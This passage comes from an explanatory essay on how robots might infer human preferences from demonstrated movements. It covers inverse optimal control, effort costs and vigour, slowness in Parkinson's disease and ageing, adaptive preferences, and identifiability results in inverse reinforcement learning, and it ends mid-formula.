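Weights that can change during a movement can match a recording in far more ways than fixed weights can. The 2026 analysis allowed a new set of seven weights for every two time steps. A 0.7-second movement recorded 100 times a second would have 35 sets, or 245 weights, but its two joint angles would give only 140 numbers to fit. The risk of fitting chance variation is greatest for weights specific to one person and posture, because the researchers estimated these from three movements, compared with 75 for the shared weights.

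One test of an explanation is whether it predicts movements that the learner hasn't seen. Mehrdad and colleagues had tried this in 2025 with two people from the same experiment. They divided each movement into one, six or eight sections, fitted the weights to ten of the first person's movements from each posture, and then predicted that person's other ten and all 20 of the second person's. The average errors, in degrees, were:

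| Sections | Weights | Movements used for fitting | Same person, new movements | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 56 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

Going from one section to six improved the predictions for both people, so the extra weights captured a real pattern in the movements. Going from six to eight improved the predictions for the first person but made them slightly worse for the second. With only two people, that difference could be chance. The 2026 analysis included far more people, but it fitted the shared weights to movements from all of them, so it didn't test the weights on anyone new.

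Even good predictions don't show that a person's priorities change during a reach. In both analyses, the weight on joint acceleration was high at the start and end of the movement and lower in the middle. Taken literally, these weights mean people mind acceleration most when they start and stop.

The cup on its rail shows how a cost that never changes could produce the same pattern. With a constant weight on squared acceleration, the model predicts an abrupt start and stop, so the fit has to raise the weight near the ends to make them gentler. If the weight is proportional to 1 ÷ (s(1 − s)), where s is the fraction of the movement's duration that has passed, the predicted movement is exactly the minimum-jerk movement. This weight is 2.8 times as high a tenth of the way through as at the midpoint.

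A person with a constant cost on jerk would therefore move identically to a person with this changing cost on acceleration. Neither analysis included jerk among its seven costs, though both included torque change, which is closely related, so the missing cost may not be the whole explanation. But a better fit alone can't show that the weights really change.

The analyses also differ on energy. Berret and colleagues concluded that most people minimised a mixture of energy and joint acceleration, while Mehrdad and colleagues later found that energy mattered little. The later team suggests that the two methods scale the costs differently, and that when errors are as large as the baseline's, many mixtures fit about equally badly. A designer who wanted to know how much people mind using energy would get conflicting answers from the same experiment, and would still have to decide whether such a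 cost counts as something people want.

### What measurement noise does

Recordings contain measurement errors as well as the person's own variation. Calculating jerk greatly magnifies the measurement errors because it involves taking differences between neighbouring values three times. Suppose a camera records the cup 100 times a second with a random error of 0.1 mm. The error in the calculated jerk is then about 450 metres per second cubed, more than five times the largest true jerk in the 0.6-second movement. Researchers usually smooth their recordings first, as Berret and colleagues did, but heavy smoothing can make a movement look gentler than it was.

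The choice of inverse method matters too. One fast, widely used method inserts the recorded movement into the mathematical conditions that an optimal movement must meet, then looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying them. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024) cites earlier work in which joint-angle errors of 0.1 degrees were enough to make this method fail badly.

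The slower alternative calculates a complete optimal movement for each set of weights and compares it with the recording, as Berret and colleagues did. Bečanović and colleagues searched for the weights and the movement at the same time, which gave equivalent results about 15 times faster. They tested their method on a simulated two-joint arm with known weights, adding 0.1 to 10 degrees of noise to each joint.

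The error in the recovered movement grew steadily with the noise and was 2.4 degrees in the median case. The recovered weights were close to the true ones at most noise levels, but at some they were wrong even though the movement was nearly right. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to cost functions that favour similar movements, such as those on joint speed and joint jerk. Shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the movement, so a little noise can determine which one the method gives the weight to.

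They fitted each set of weights to a single movement, and suggest that using several would help. The simulated arm also moved exactly as the model assumed, which a person's arm would not. The wrong weights would do little harm for a robot that only has to reproduce the reach. But a learner that uses the weights to estimate how much of a movement was due to the body could subtract the wrong amount when the person does a different task.

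## Effort as a limit and as a preference

A person's reward for a movement is the task reward minus a penalty for effort. Energy, torque change and the other candidates are proposed formulas for that penalty. Even with the right formula, a designer has to decide whether a robot acting for the person should take the penalty into account.

Suppose someone comes home with a box of books and leaves them in a pile beside the bookcase. The task reward is 5 points for books in order on the shelves and 2 for a pile, but shelving takes 4 points of effort and piling takes half a point. The person therefore nets 1.5 points from the pile and only 1 from shelving. A robot that copies the result will make piles, but one that maximizes the task reward and can shelve books with little effort will put them on the shelves, which will presumably please the person.

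### The argument for dropping effort

The reasoning behind the second robot has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The person traded the task against exertion.
2. The exertion was theirs.
3. A robot that acts for them spares them the exertion.
4. So the robot should pursue the task reward alone.

The conclusion applies to what the robot should do after it has inferred the reward. While inferring the reward, the robot has to keep the effort cost in its model of the person, or it will conclude that the person likes piles.

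The first premise assumes that exertion counted against the task, but some people enjoy exertion. Suppose a gardener spends Saturday digging a vegetable bed by hand, and values the finished bed at 3 points and the digging at another 4. A learner that subtracts a standard 10 points for that much digging will infer that the bed is worth more than 10, so its robot will dig the next bed before the gardener can. The gardener then gets the 3 points for the bed but loses the 4 for digging it.

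People who dislike exertion differ in how much they dislike it, so a learner that applies the same penalty for effort to all of them will often be wrong. In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, people chose between reaches against different resistances, and the researchers compared their choices with the energy the reaches used. On average, the weight people gave to effort roughly matched the energy used, but as many overvalued effort as undervalued it. A learner that assumes the two always match will therefore overestimate how much some people want the result and underestimate it for others.

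### Effort that returns when someone uses the result

Failures of the other two premises are harder to notice. Consider a person with a painful shoulder who keeps their everyday cups on a low shelf. A robot learning from this person notices that they avoid raising their arm, and infers that they would have used the high shelf if it didn't hurt. That may well be right, but the robot, which has no such limitation, then moves the cups to the high shelf, out of the person's reach.

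The robot has put the cups away for the person, who still has to take them down. Suppose the high shelf is worth 3 points a day because it leaves the worktop clear, but each reach up to it subtracts 2 points because it hurts the person. The household uses six cups a day, and the low shelf counts as zero.

| Who puts the cups away | Who takes them down | Value of the high shelf per day |
|---|---|---|
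| The person | The person | 3 − 24 = −21 |
| The robot | The person | 3 − 12 = −9 |
| The robot | The robot | 3 |

The high shelf is better only if the robot also takes down at least five of the six cups. When the robot's battery is flat, the person would be better off with the low shelf.

A demonstrator may also be saving someone else effort. For example, a carer with healthy shoulders may put an elderly man's cups on the low shelf because he has a bad shoulder. A learner that considers only the carer's effort will find that the high shelf was hardly any more trouble, and so will correctly treat the low shelf as part of the task. If the carer has a bad shoulder too, the same learner could wrongly conclude that the carer was only saving their own effort, and leave the low shelf out of the task.

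The same demonstration can also call for different behaviour from the robot, depending on its task. Suppose a person with a bad knee walks from the gate to the front door across the grass, which is 30 metres, instead of by the path, which is 60. If every 10 metres causes them one point of pain, the short cut saves 3 points, so they mind the wear on the lawn by less than 3 points a crossing, though they may still mind it. A robot that brings in the post alone should take the path, since the longer walk doesn't hurt it. A robot that carries the person's shopping beside them should cross the grass with them. If the person asks the robot where to lay new paving stones, the short cut is a good place.

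The robot's reward should include a physical limit only if that limit will also affect how the person uses the result. The shoulder meets this condition when the person takes down their own cups, but the knee doesn't when the robot fetches the post, because it affected only the demonstration. The argument for dropping effort relies on the assumption that every limit is like the knee.

### Preferences formed under a limit

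Suppose a surgeon repairs the shoulder. If the person moves the cups to the high shelf the following week, they were using the low shelf only because of their shoulder. But they may leave the cups where they are, because after ten years of cooking with everything at waist height they have come to like it. In that case, the limit caused a preference that remains after the repair.

Philosophers call preferences that people have adjusted to their circumstances adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, the problem is that the fox's view changed without the fox noticing, to relieve the frustration of wanting something out of reach. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to enjoy what is available. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised a related worry that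 people living in poverty or under oppression may report being content because they have stopped hoping for anything better.

A learner that took this to mean it should discount any preference shaped by a limit would overrule disabled people about their own lives. Elizabeth Barnes objects to that step in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Everyone forms preferences under constraints, so those constraints don't by themselves show that a preference is mistaken. Dismissing a disabled person's satisfaction as adaptation assumes that disability makes a life worse, which is the point in dispute.

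Barnes's objection seems right for cups, at least as a default. The robot can offer to fetch things from the high shelf and see whether the person accepts. If they decline, it has no good reason to keep looking for the preference they would have had with a better shoulder.

### Moving faster for a reward

People move faster towards things they want more, so a learner can't attribute a demonstrator's speed to the body alone, even after allowing for the size of the target. Researchers call a person's speed over a given distance their vigour.

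Summerside, Shadmehr and Ahmed (2018), in *Vigor of reaching movements*, had 20 people hold the handle of a robot arm and move an unseen cursor out to a ring 14 cm away and back. A marker showed which quarter of the ring to aim for. In each block of 100 reaches, reaches to one quarter of the ring were rewarded with a flash of the ring, a pleasant sound and four points. The points did not affect pay, which was 15 dollars for everyone. Accuracy hardly mattered, because the cursor could cross the ring anywhere within a 100-degree arc, and it did so in more than 99.9 per cent of the reaches analysed.

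When a quadrant carried the reward, people started moving towards it 15 milliseconds sooner and took 4.6 per cent less time to reach it. Their top speed rose by 1.9 per cent. They had already received the reward when they moved back, and they did so no faster than usual. The effects were small, but so was the reward. The arm and the distance were the same in both conditions.

The chance of a reward also affects how fast people reach. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* (Korbisch and Ahmed, 2026) reports two experiments, with 42 and 22 people, in which four targets had a 0, 33, 66 or 100 per cent chance of giving a reward. People reached faster for the targets with a higher chance, with no loss of accuracy. When they had to discover the chances for themselves, the difference in speed appeared only as they learned.

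Korbisch and Ahmed also found that the return movement was faster after an unexpected reward and slower after a disappointment. The difference emerged about a fifth of a second after the person learned the outcome. The value of returning was the same in both cases, so a learner that infers the value of a destination from movement speed would wrongly conclude that people wanted to get back to the start more after an unexpected reward.

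People trying to move as fast as they can may still have speed in reserve. In *The dissociable effects of reward on sequential motor behavior*, 74 people practised a chain of eight reaches. The researchers told the unpaid groups to move as fast and accurately as possible, and told the others that faster times would earn more money. The paid groups quickly cut their times early in training, including one that received no feedback and one that received random feedback.

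### Paying effort to save time

Taken alone, the argument for dropping effort implies that people should welcome a machine that does all the work. *The value of time in the invigoration of human movements when interacting* (Verdel, Bruneau and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this. Twelve people wore a robotic exoskeleton that would raise their forearm to a target accurately and without any effort from them. In the slowest condition, it took six times as long as the person normally would. If they tried to move faster, the exoskeleton resisted with a force scaled to their own strength.

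All twelve participants pushed the exoskeleton to move faster than its schedule. For the larger upward movements in the slowest condition, they did about 7 joules of work on average, roughly five times what lifting the forearm normally takes. They still moved more slowly than their usual pace, which would have required about 12 joules. On the way down, the weight of the arm was enough to push the exoskeleton ahead of schedule, and they did almost no work.

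So the participants seem to have been weighing effort against time. They were neither saving effort however long it took nor simply pushing out of habit. Verdel and colleagues note that finishing each movement sooner also let people leave the experiment sooner, which may be part of the reason. A household robot's owner also has other things to do, and may likewise put in more effort to save time.

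A simple formula shows what this trade-off means for a learner. Let T be the duration of a movement, c the cost of each second it takes, and e a number that says how costly speed is for this body. Then

total cost = c × T + e ÷ T

The first term grows if the person dawdles and the second if they rush. The total is lowest when

T = √(e ÷ c)

In Summerside and colleagues' experiment, a 4.6 per cent shorter movement implies that e ÷ c fell by about 9 per cent. Since the arm hadn't changed, the cost of a second must have risen by about 10 per cent. (This ignores the fact that people also reached slightly further for the reward.)

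Only the ratio of e to c affects the duration. Someone who takes 2 seconds to lift a pan onto the stove may have an e of 4 and a c of 1, or an e of 16 and a c of 4. The first person has an ordinary arm and is in no special hurry, while the second has a weak arm and badly wants the pan on the stove. The best duration for a robot arm with an e of 1 is 1 second if it works for the first person and half a second if it works for the second. A learner that attributes the 2 seconds entirely to the body has no value for c, so it cannot choose a pace.

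The cost of a second, c, depends partly on the body as well as on the task. Moving slowly uses energy too, because the body has to keep working for as long as the movement lasts.

### Slow movement in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease makes people move slowly, a symptom called bradykinesia. In *Moving, fast and slow*, Herz and Brown (2023) explain that patients still move faster over longer distances, as everyone does, but move too slowly at every distance. One explanation is that they cannot go faster. Another is that they could, but the disease has changed how they weigh the effort.

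Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer set out to separate these explanations in 2007. They compared seven patients, whose average age was 66, with seven healthy people of similar age. Participants rested an arm on a sled that floated on air and reached for targets 6, 12 or 16 cm away without seeing their hand. In each condition, the hand's top speed had to fall within a set range, from 17–37 cm per second in the slowest to 77–97 in the fastest. If it didn't, a computer voice said "Too slow" or "Too fast" and the attempt did not count. Everyone continued until they had made 20 valid reaches in each condition.

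When the patients had to match the healthy group's speed, their reaches were just as accurate, smooth and straight. This suggests that they don't normally move slowly to make up for an inaccurate arm, because if they did, their reaches should have scattered more than the healthy group's at matched speeds. But the patients needed more attempts, and the gap widened in the conditions that demanded the most acceleration, which also took the most power. The patients who were most sensitive to these demands had the most severe symptoms.

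Mazzoni and colleagues concluded that the patients could make normal movements but were less likely to choose them, because the disease had made their brains give more weight to the energy a movement uses. They said the patients lacked "motor motivation", which they thought worked outside awareness. In terms of the formula, the patients had a larger e. Verdel and colleagues point out that a misjudged cost of time, or a smaller c, would explain the slowness equally well.

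Later evidence is mixed. *Motivational Modulation of Self-Initiated and Externally Triggered Movement Speed Induced by Threat* reports that patients moved 8 to 9 per cent faster to avoid a possible mild electric shock, so their usual pace was not their limit. Healthy people sped up by 13 to 15 per cent, though the difference between the groups was not significant. If the patients were slow mostly because they weren't using their full ability, we would expect them to speed up more than healthy people did.

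Work on ageing fits the effort account better. Summerside, Courter and colleagues (2024) asked whether older people move slowly because rewards mean less to them or because moving takes them more effort. According to CU Boulder's *Why do we move slower the older we get* (2024), both young and old participants responded even to small rewards. When young adults had to move a few extra pounds, they behaved like the older participants. They reached the reward sooner by reacting more quickly, which took less energy than moving faster.

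In healthy people, however, *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making* found that making movements more tiring had weaker and more variable effects than making them take longer. The idea of motor motivation predicts that people will be slower to start an effortful movement. Of the 31 participants, 7 showed the opposite in one task and 10 in another.

Herz and Brown doubt that the patients are saving energy. Very slow movements use more energy than normal ones, and patients spend more energy than other people on walking. They are also slow to relax a grip, which wastes effort. All seven patients in the 2007 study reached the required speeds, but if the disease makes fast movements rarer, enough attempts will still eventually produce 20 of them. A severely affected patient without medication might never reach that number. When patients tap a finger repeatedly,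 the taps become slower and smaller, which looks more like a failing ability than a growing reluctance to make the effort.

Herz and Brown suggest instead that patients have trouble switching between holding still and moving, and that the brain may treat this difficulty as a further kind of effort. They concede that being more sensitive to effort and being less able to exert it would look the same in most behaviour, and both may contribute.

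This dispute matters less when a robot acts in the patient's place. Whether the patient cannot move faster or finds it too much effort, the robot doesn't have that difficulty and should not imitate the slow pace. The more serious mistake would be to infer from the pace that the patient cares little about the result. Herz and Brown review an experiment in which patients squeezed a handle for money, with and without their medication. The best-fitting model used separate parameters for how readily a command activated the muscles and how strongly money increased the force. The first was associated with slowness and the second with apathy, a loss of motivation that affects only some patients.

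Patients' own accounts support this. In *Meaningful digital mobility outcomes for people with Parkinson's disease*, the most common complaint about slowness in daily life was that it restricted what a person could get done in a day. A 57-year-old woman said that cooking dinner took her about an hour and a half, while her husband could do it in 20 minutes. A learner that took her slowness as indifference to dinner would have it backwards, since she put up with far more than he did to make it.

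### Keeping, dropping or replacing the effort cost

Whether a learner should drop the effort penalty from a robot's reward depends on who will exert themselves after the robot has finished, and on their physical abilities. A recording of someone putting cups on a low shelf doesn't show this. It depends on how the household divides its work, which may change when the robot arrives. If the person will still reach for the cups, the reward should keep the penalty for reaching, and it should be estimated for that person because people differ so much in how they value effort.

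The learner would also have to know whether the person would make the same choice without the limit. The gardener would keep digging, and the person whose shoulder was repaired might keep the low shelf. In both cases, a preference that looked like an effect of the body belongs in the task reward.

Where the exertion does disappear, dropping its cost can leave the robot with no reason to be economical. Suppose a person carries six bags of shopping upstairs in one trip because climbing the stairs hurts. If the cost of that pain is removed and nothing replaces it, the robot is indifferent between one trip and six. It needs its own costs for battery charge, motor wear and the time people spend waiting for it or squeezing past it on the stairs. Its designers can measure the first two. The cost of waiting is the person's c, which the learner has to separate from their e.

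Any of these treatments could be right for the woman who takes an hour and a half to cook dinner. If a robot cooks for her, it should replace her effort penalty with its own. If she cooks while the robot chops the vegetables and hands her the pans, it has to work at a pace and height that suit her. If she likes cooking, the robot should leave some of it to her, but timing her is unlikely to show whether she does.

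## Whether behaviour alone can tell wants from limits

Suppose the person with the cup repeats the movement a hundred times, and the cup lands within a millimetre of a spot 8 mm to the left of the tray's centre every time. Random scatter can't explain the offset. But the person may have a precise arm and want the cup exactly there, or may want it in the centre and have an arm that always pulls to the left. Another hundred repetitions with the same result would fit both explanations equally well.

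### Explanations that fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, their term for the human model, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. Their learner has an unrealistic advantage because it is given what the person would do in every situation and only has to split that behaviour into a planner and a reward.

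Even so, every reward function fits. For any reward one cares to name, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, if only the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward. Three of the pairs that fit are very easy to construct:

- **A capable person:** each action they take earns a point, and they always choose the action that scores best.
- **A person who does the reverse of what they want:** each action they take loses a point, and they always choose the action that scores worst.
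- **A person who wants nothing:** every action scores zero, and they behave this way regardless.

So the person with the cup may love landing it 8 mm to the left, hate it but do it every time, or not care. A robot built on the first explanation would put the cup on that spot, one built on the second would put it anywhere else, and one built on the third would have no reason to move it. A compromise between these explanations wouldn't guarantee a good outcome either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward that fits the evidence is at least half the worst possible loss.

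### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward. Their argument against relying on it has four steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour. A pair that fits therefore can't have a much shorter description than the behaviour itself.
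2. Given a description of the behaviour, a few more lines of code are enough to write down any of the three pairs above.
3. Those pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. An explanation that people would find sensible has to include how clumsy the person is and in which circumstances, so it is probably longer.

The fourth step is a conjecture based on how detailed human biases are and how long people have failed to find a simple theory of them. The first three steps require a programming language in which the necessary operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

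A further result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the reward in any sensible explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants the cup in the centre from someone who wants it anywhere else but acts against that wish.

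Preferring the shorter program does no better with the two ordinary explanations of the cup's position. A program for the clumsy person has to record that the arm pulls 8 mm away from the intended spot, and a program for the precise person has to record that the intended spot is itself 8 mm off. Both programs contain the same number, so neither is clearly shorter.

One could ask the person to walk round to the other side of the table. If their arm pulls to their left, the cup should land 8 mm to the other side of the centre. If they want the cup at a particular spot on the tray, it should land where it did before. This is a good test, but it assumes that the pull is fixed relative to the arm and the wish relative to the tray. With a planner whose pull reverses when the person changes sides, clumsiness would also explain the second result.

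Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation alone can't supply the premises needed to tell wants from limits, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wanted and where they went wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. Bodies are a favourable case, because hardly anyone would dispute that an arm's abilities don't depend on which way a tray is facing. Engineers can also measure those abilities separately, for example on tasks with known goals.

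### One demonstrator with a known body

Now suppose the learner has all that. It knows the person's dynamics exactly, and the person is Boltzmann-rational, taking the future into account as well as the next step. There is then a formula for every reward that fits. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take it from a 2021 paper by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch:

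r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes it. λ is 1/β, so it is large for an erratic person. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. v(s) is the person's expected total reward from state s onwards, including a bonus that the model adds for varied behaviour. E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states the action might lead to, and this average depends on the person's body.

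The learner can observe π but not v. For any choice of v, with one value per state, the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the recorded behaviour. In a task with a hundred states, a hundred numbers therefore remain undetermined, however long the learner watches.

A single decision shows what this freedom amounts to. A person can try to lift a cup onto a high shelf or leave it on the worktop, and a failed attempt leaves it on the worktop too. Nothing else follows, so there is no discounting, and λ is 1. Let "gain" be how much better the shelf is than the worktop. The formula then reduces to

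log of the odds of trying = chance of success × gain − effort

Anna succeeds nine times in ten and tries on 93 per cent of occasions, so the log of the odds that she tries is 2.6. A gain of 4 points and an effort of 1 fit this exactly, since 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. A gain of 10 and an effort of 6.4 fit equally well, as do a gain of zero and an effort of −2.6. The last pair would mean that Anna enjoys lifting cups and doesn't mind where they end up. A robot that put the cups away for her would be very useful if the effort were 6.4, but a nuisance if it were −2.6.

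### Two demonstrators with different bodies

Ben has a weaker arm, succeeds half the time and tries on 73 per cent of occasions. If he and Anna have the same reward, there are now two equations:

0.9 × gain − effort = 2.6

0.5 × gain − effort = 1.0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.4 × gain = 1.6, so the gain is 4 and the effort is 1. We can find both values because their bodies differ, and we could not have found them by watching Anna alone, however long we watched. If people try less often when they are less likely to succeed, they must care about succeeding.

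In longer tasks, v differs between the two people, because someone with a strong arm can expect more reward from the same starting point. Rolland and colleagues write the formula once for each person and set the two expressions for the reward equal, which gives one equation for every combination of state and action. The unknowns are the two people's values of v, so there are two per state. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. The reward is identifiable up to that constant if and only if the equations leave no other freedom, which means their matrix must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

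In an example with two states, a cup is either on the table or on the tray, and the two possible actions are lifting it across and leaving it alone. There are four unknowns, so the rank must be three. Leaving the cup alone keeps it in place for either person and gives one equation for each state. Lifting it from the table gives a third equation, which is redundant if both people succeed equally often, so the rank stays at two. The rank rises to three if their success rates differ at all.

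Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a simulated grid of 100 squares. The two demonstrators differed only in how often their steps went to a random neighbouring square, which was 20 per cent of the time for one and 40 per cent for the other. The method recovered the reward of every action in every square, up to a constant. It also did so when the two demonstrators had the same rate of random steps but different discount factors. However, the demonstrators behaved exactly as the model assumed, and the learner was given each one's rate of random steps.

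### What breaks the comparison

The calculation for Anna and Ben depends heavily on their success rates. If the learner believes that Ben succeeds 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, it estimates the gain at 5.3 and the effort at 2.2, more than twice the true figure. The error grows as the two success rates get closer, because the learner divides by the difference between them. For longer tasks, Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin. A computed measure of how close the equations are to losing a rank must exceed the error in the dynamics by a factor that grows with the number of actions. Recordings can supply some of the missing information, such as how often Ben succeeds, but they can't show how often he expects to succeed, and he decides whether to try based on that expectation.

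The assumption of a shared reward is harder to defend. Two people may agree about where cups belong and still differ in how much they mind lifting them. If Ben's shoulder hurts, so that his effort is 2.5 points instead of 1, he will try on only 38 per cent of occasions. A learner that assumes a common reward will attribute his reluctance to his lower chance of success and infer a gain of 7.75 points, nearly twice the true one. If Ben instead enjoys lifting, with an effort of −0.6, he will try as often as Anna does. The learner will then infer that success makes no difference to either of them and that both lift cups because they enjoy it.

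This weakness is awkward because the method needs people with different bodies, who are the least likely to find the same movement equally effortful. It might be better to compare the same person under two sets of dynamics. Rolland and colleagues note that their results would also cover a single expert who adapts as the environment changes. With a joystick, a designer could make the robot's grip less reliable without making the stick harder to move. The effort of moving the stick and the person's wishes would then probably stay the same while the chance of success changed. The person would need time to learn the new odds, but wouldn't have to be told what to aim for.

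Some preferences can't be inferred from behaviour, however many demonstrators are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward isn't identifiable if the state includes a variable that the demonstrator's actions don't affect, such as the weather. A person who likes sunshine and one who doesn't may behave identically, because neither can change the weather. This is harmless if the robot can't change the variable either, but a physical limit can stop a person from controlling something that a robot could easily change. To somebody who can't reach the window latch, a draught is like the weather. They may put on a jumper, but a dislike of the draught that stays the same whatever they do doesn't affect their choices, so a robot that could close the window can't tell from their behaviour how much they would like it to.

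Restricting the reward to a few known features can help identify it. For a simulated firm whose productivity varied by chance, Rolland and colleagues couldn't identify a general reward from the behaviour of two demonstrators. When they assumed that the reward depended on three quantities from the firm's accounts, they could recover the weight on each quantity exactly.

A robot may not need the full reward. If a third demonstrator with the robot's own dynamics would add no information about the reward beyond what the first two provide, then every reward that fits the first two also gives the robot the right behaviour. Rolland and colleagues express this as another condition on rank. The condition involves only the dynamics and discount factors, so a designer with good models of two people and a robot could check it before recording any demonstrations. In a simulated grid with wind that no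 demonstrator controlled, four demonstrators were enough to learn how to act well under new wind patterns, although they did not identify the reward.

### Small errors about the body

Skalse and Abate study what happens when the learner's model of the dynamics is slightly wrong. They measure the error in an inferred reward by comparing its ranking of policies with the true reward's ranking, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. The error is 0 if the rankings match and 1 if one reverses the other. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a learner that picked a reward at random would get an error of roughly 0.5.

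If the learner's dynamics differ from the person's, even for one action in one state, nothing guarantees an error below 0.5. The proof of this covers perfectly optimal demonstrators, Boltzmann-rational ones and those that maximum-entropy methods assume, because in all three models behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action.

A person who misses the tray one time in ten when placing a cup quickly will behave the same under two different rewards. The first gives zero points whether the cup lands or misses. The second gives 1 point if it lands and takes away 9 if it misses, which also averages zero. For a body that misses 9 per cent of the time, the second reward averages 0.1 points. Multiplying that reward by a thousand raises the average to 100 points, but the person who misses one time in ten still behaves the same way. Scaling a reward like this can make any difference between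 two bodies, however small, matter enormously.

Their example is an agent on a slippery floor, where a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward could give one point for any move right. Another could subtract one point for a straight move right and give two for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves left. Both average one point per step to the right, so an agent on that floor would behave the same under both. On a firm floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

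A reward inferred with a correct model of the demonstrator's body can still produce bad behaviour in a robot with a different body. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two rewards can fit the same behaviour perfectly under one set of dynamics but rank all policies in nearly opposite orders under another.

An error in β is much less serious in this theory, because it multiplies the inferred reward by a constant and does not change the ranking of policies. This requires unlimited data and a reward whose scale is free to change, and the learner had neither in the spilled coffee examples.

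### How much a worst case proves

A guarantee fails if a single pair of rewards violates it, even if nobody would ever have either reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true one is kept. The theorem therefore shows that an approximately correct body model isn't enough to guarantee correct inference, but it doesn't show how large the error will usually be. In the simulated reaches of Schultheis and colleagues, ignoring signal-dependent noise made the inferred costs wrong by a factor of nearly six.

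The reward in the quick-placement example looks easy to rule out. It valued a landing or a miss only when the placement was quick, but people presumably dislike dropping a cup at any speed. Suppose the same values also apply to slow placements, which miss one time in a hundred. A slow placement then averages 0.9 points. A person with this reward would choose to go slowly, so a learner that saw them treat quick and slow placements alike could reject it.

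But the reward becomes possible again once the learner allows for effort. If the fatigue of going slowly subtracts 0.9 points for this person, they will again be indifferent between the two. A change in the effort penalty for each action can offset any change to the task reward in this way. So the ambiguity in the theorem includes the ordinary case of someone who wants the cup safely on the tray but finds slow movements tiring. Limiting how large an effort penalty the learner can infer keeps the error within bounds. A penalty of 0.9 points is plausible, but one a thousand times larger, with the stakes raised to match, usually isn't.

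### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. When actions vary continuously, the learner's estimate of the reward can be wrong by more than half the possible range even if the person behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts. Their example is a person for whom the recorded actions, and only actions almost identical to them, are unusually likely under the true reward. Such a person would have to favour a push of 3.172 newtons over one of 3.171, which Hong and colleagues reasonably consider unlikely.

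They then show that under two assumptions the error shrinks as the model improves:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence

The divergence measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less probable the person's actions are under the learner's model than in reality. One assumption is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, is that the log of an action's probability curves downwards with a curvature of at least c as the reward's parameters change.

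With unlimited data, the learner picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Under the true reward, its model fits those actions worse than the real probabilities do by exactly the divergence, so the chosen reward can fit better than the true one by at most that amount. Because of the curvature, a reward far from the best fit would fit much worse, so the true reward must be close to the chosen one.

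Curvature isn't guaranteed. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task in which going up is best when a particular number in the reward is low or high, but not in between. Anna illustrates a more common failure. Her gain and effort can rise together without changing the probability of anything she does, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues deliberately set such ambiguity aside, so their result covers a learner that has already separated wants from limits in principle and only needs to improve its model.

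They also bound the divergence by a multiple of the error in the dynamics, but the multiplier can be huge. In their grid tasks, which had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, it is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the dynamics would allow a divergence of 750, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

The experiments are more encouraging than the arithmetic. Simulated people underestimated how often their steps would go astray in three grids, and misjudged the thrust in a simulated spacecraft landing. In both settings, small divergences went with small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people landing the simulated spacecraft. These people tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as its model of them moved from a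 near-perfect pilot towards one trained on the recordings.

In each of these tests, the learner had only one number to infer, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. No penalty for effort could have explained the behaviour instead. Skalse and Abate also object to the theory because, in most real cases, several rewards fit the behaviour equally well, and because the distance Hong and colleagues use can be tiny between two weak rewards that favour opposite behaviour. These are good reasons not to treat the bound as a guarantee, but they don't undermine the practical finding that a better model of the person gives a better estimate when there are few unknowns.

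### Learning across a mismatch

A robot can perform well without a correct reward if it ends up in the right states. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that tries to visit each state as often as the demonstrator did, using its own body. They compare it with the same learner taught by an expert who has the robot's body, and bound the reward lost:

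loss ≤ γ × largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)² × mismatch

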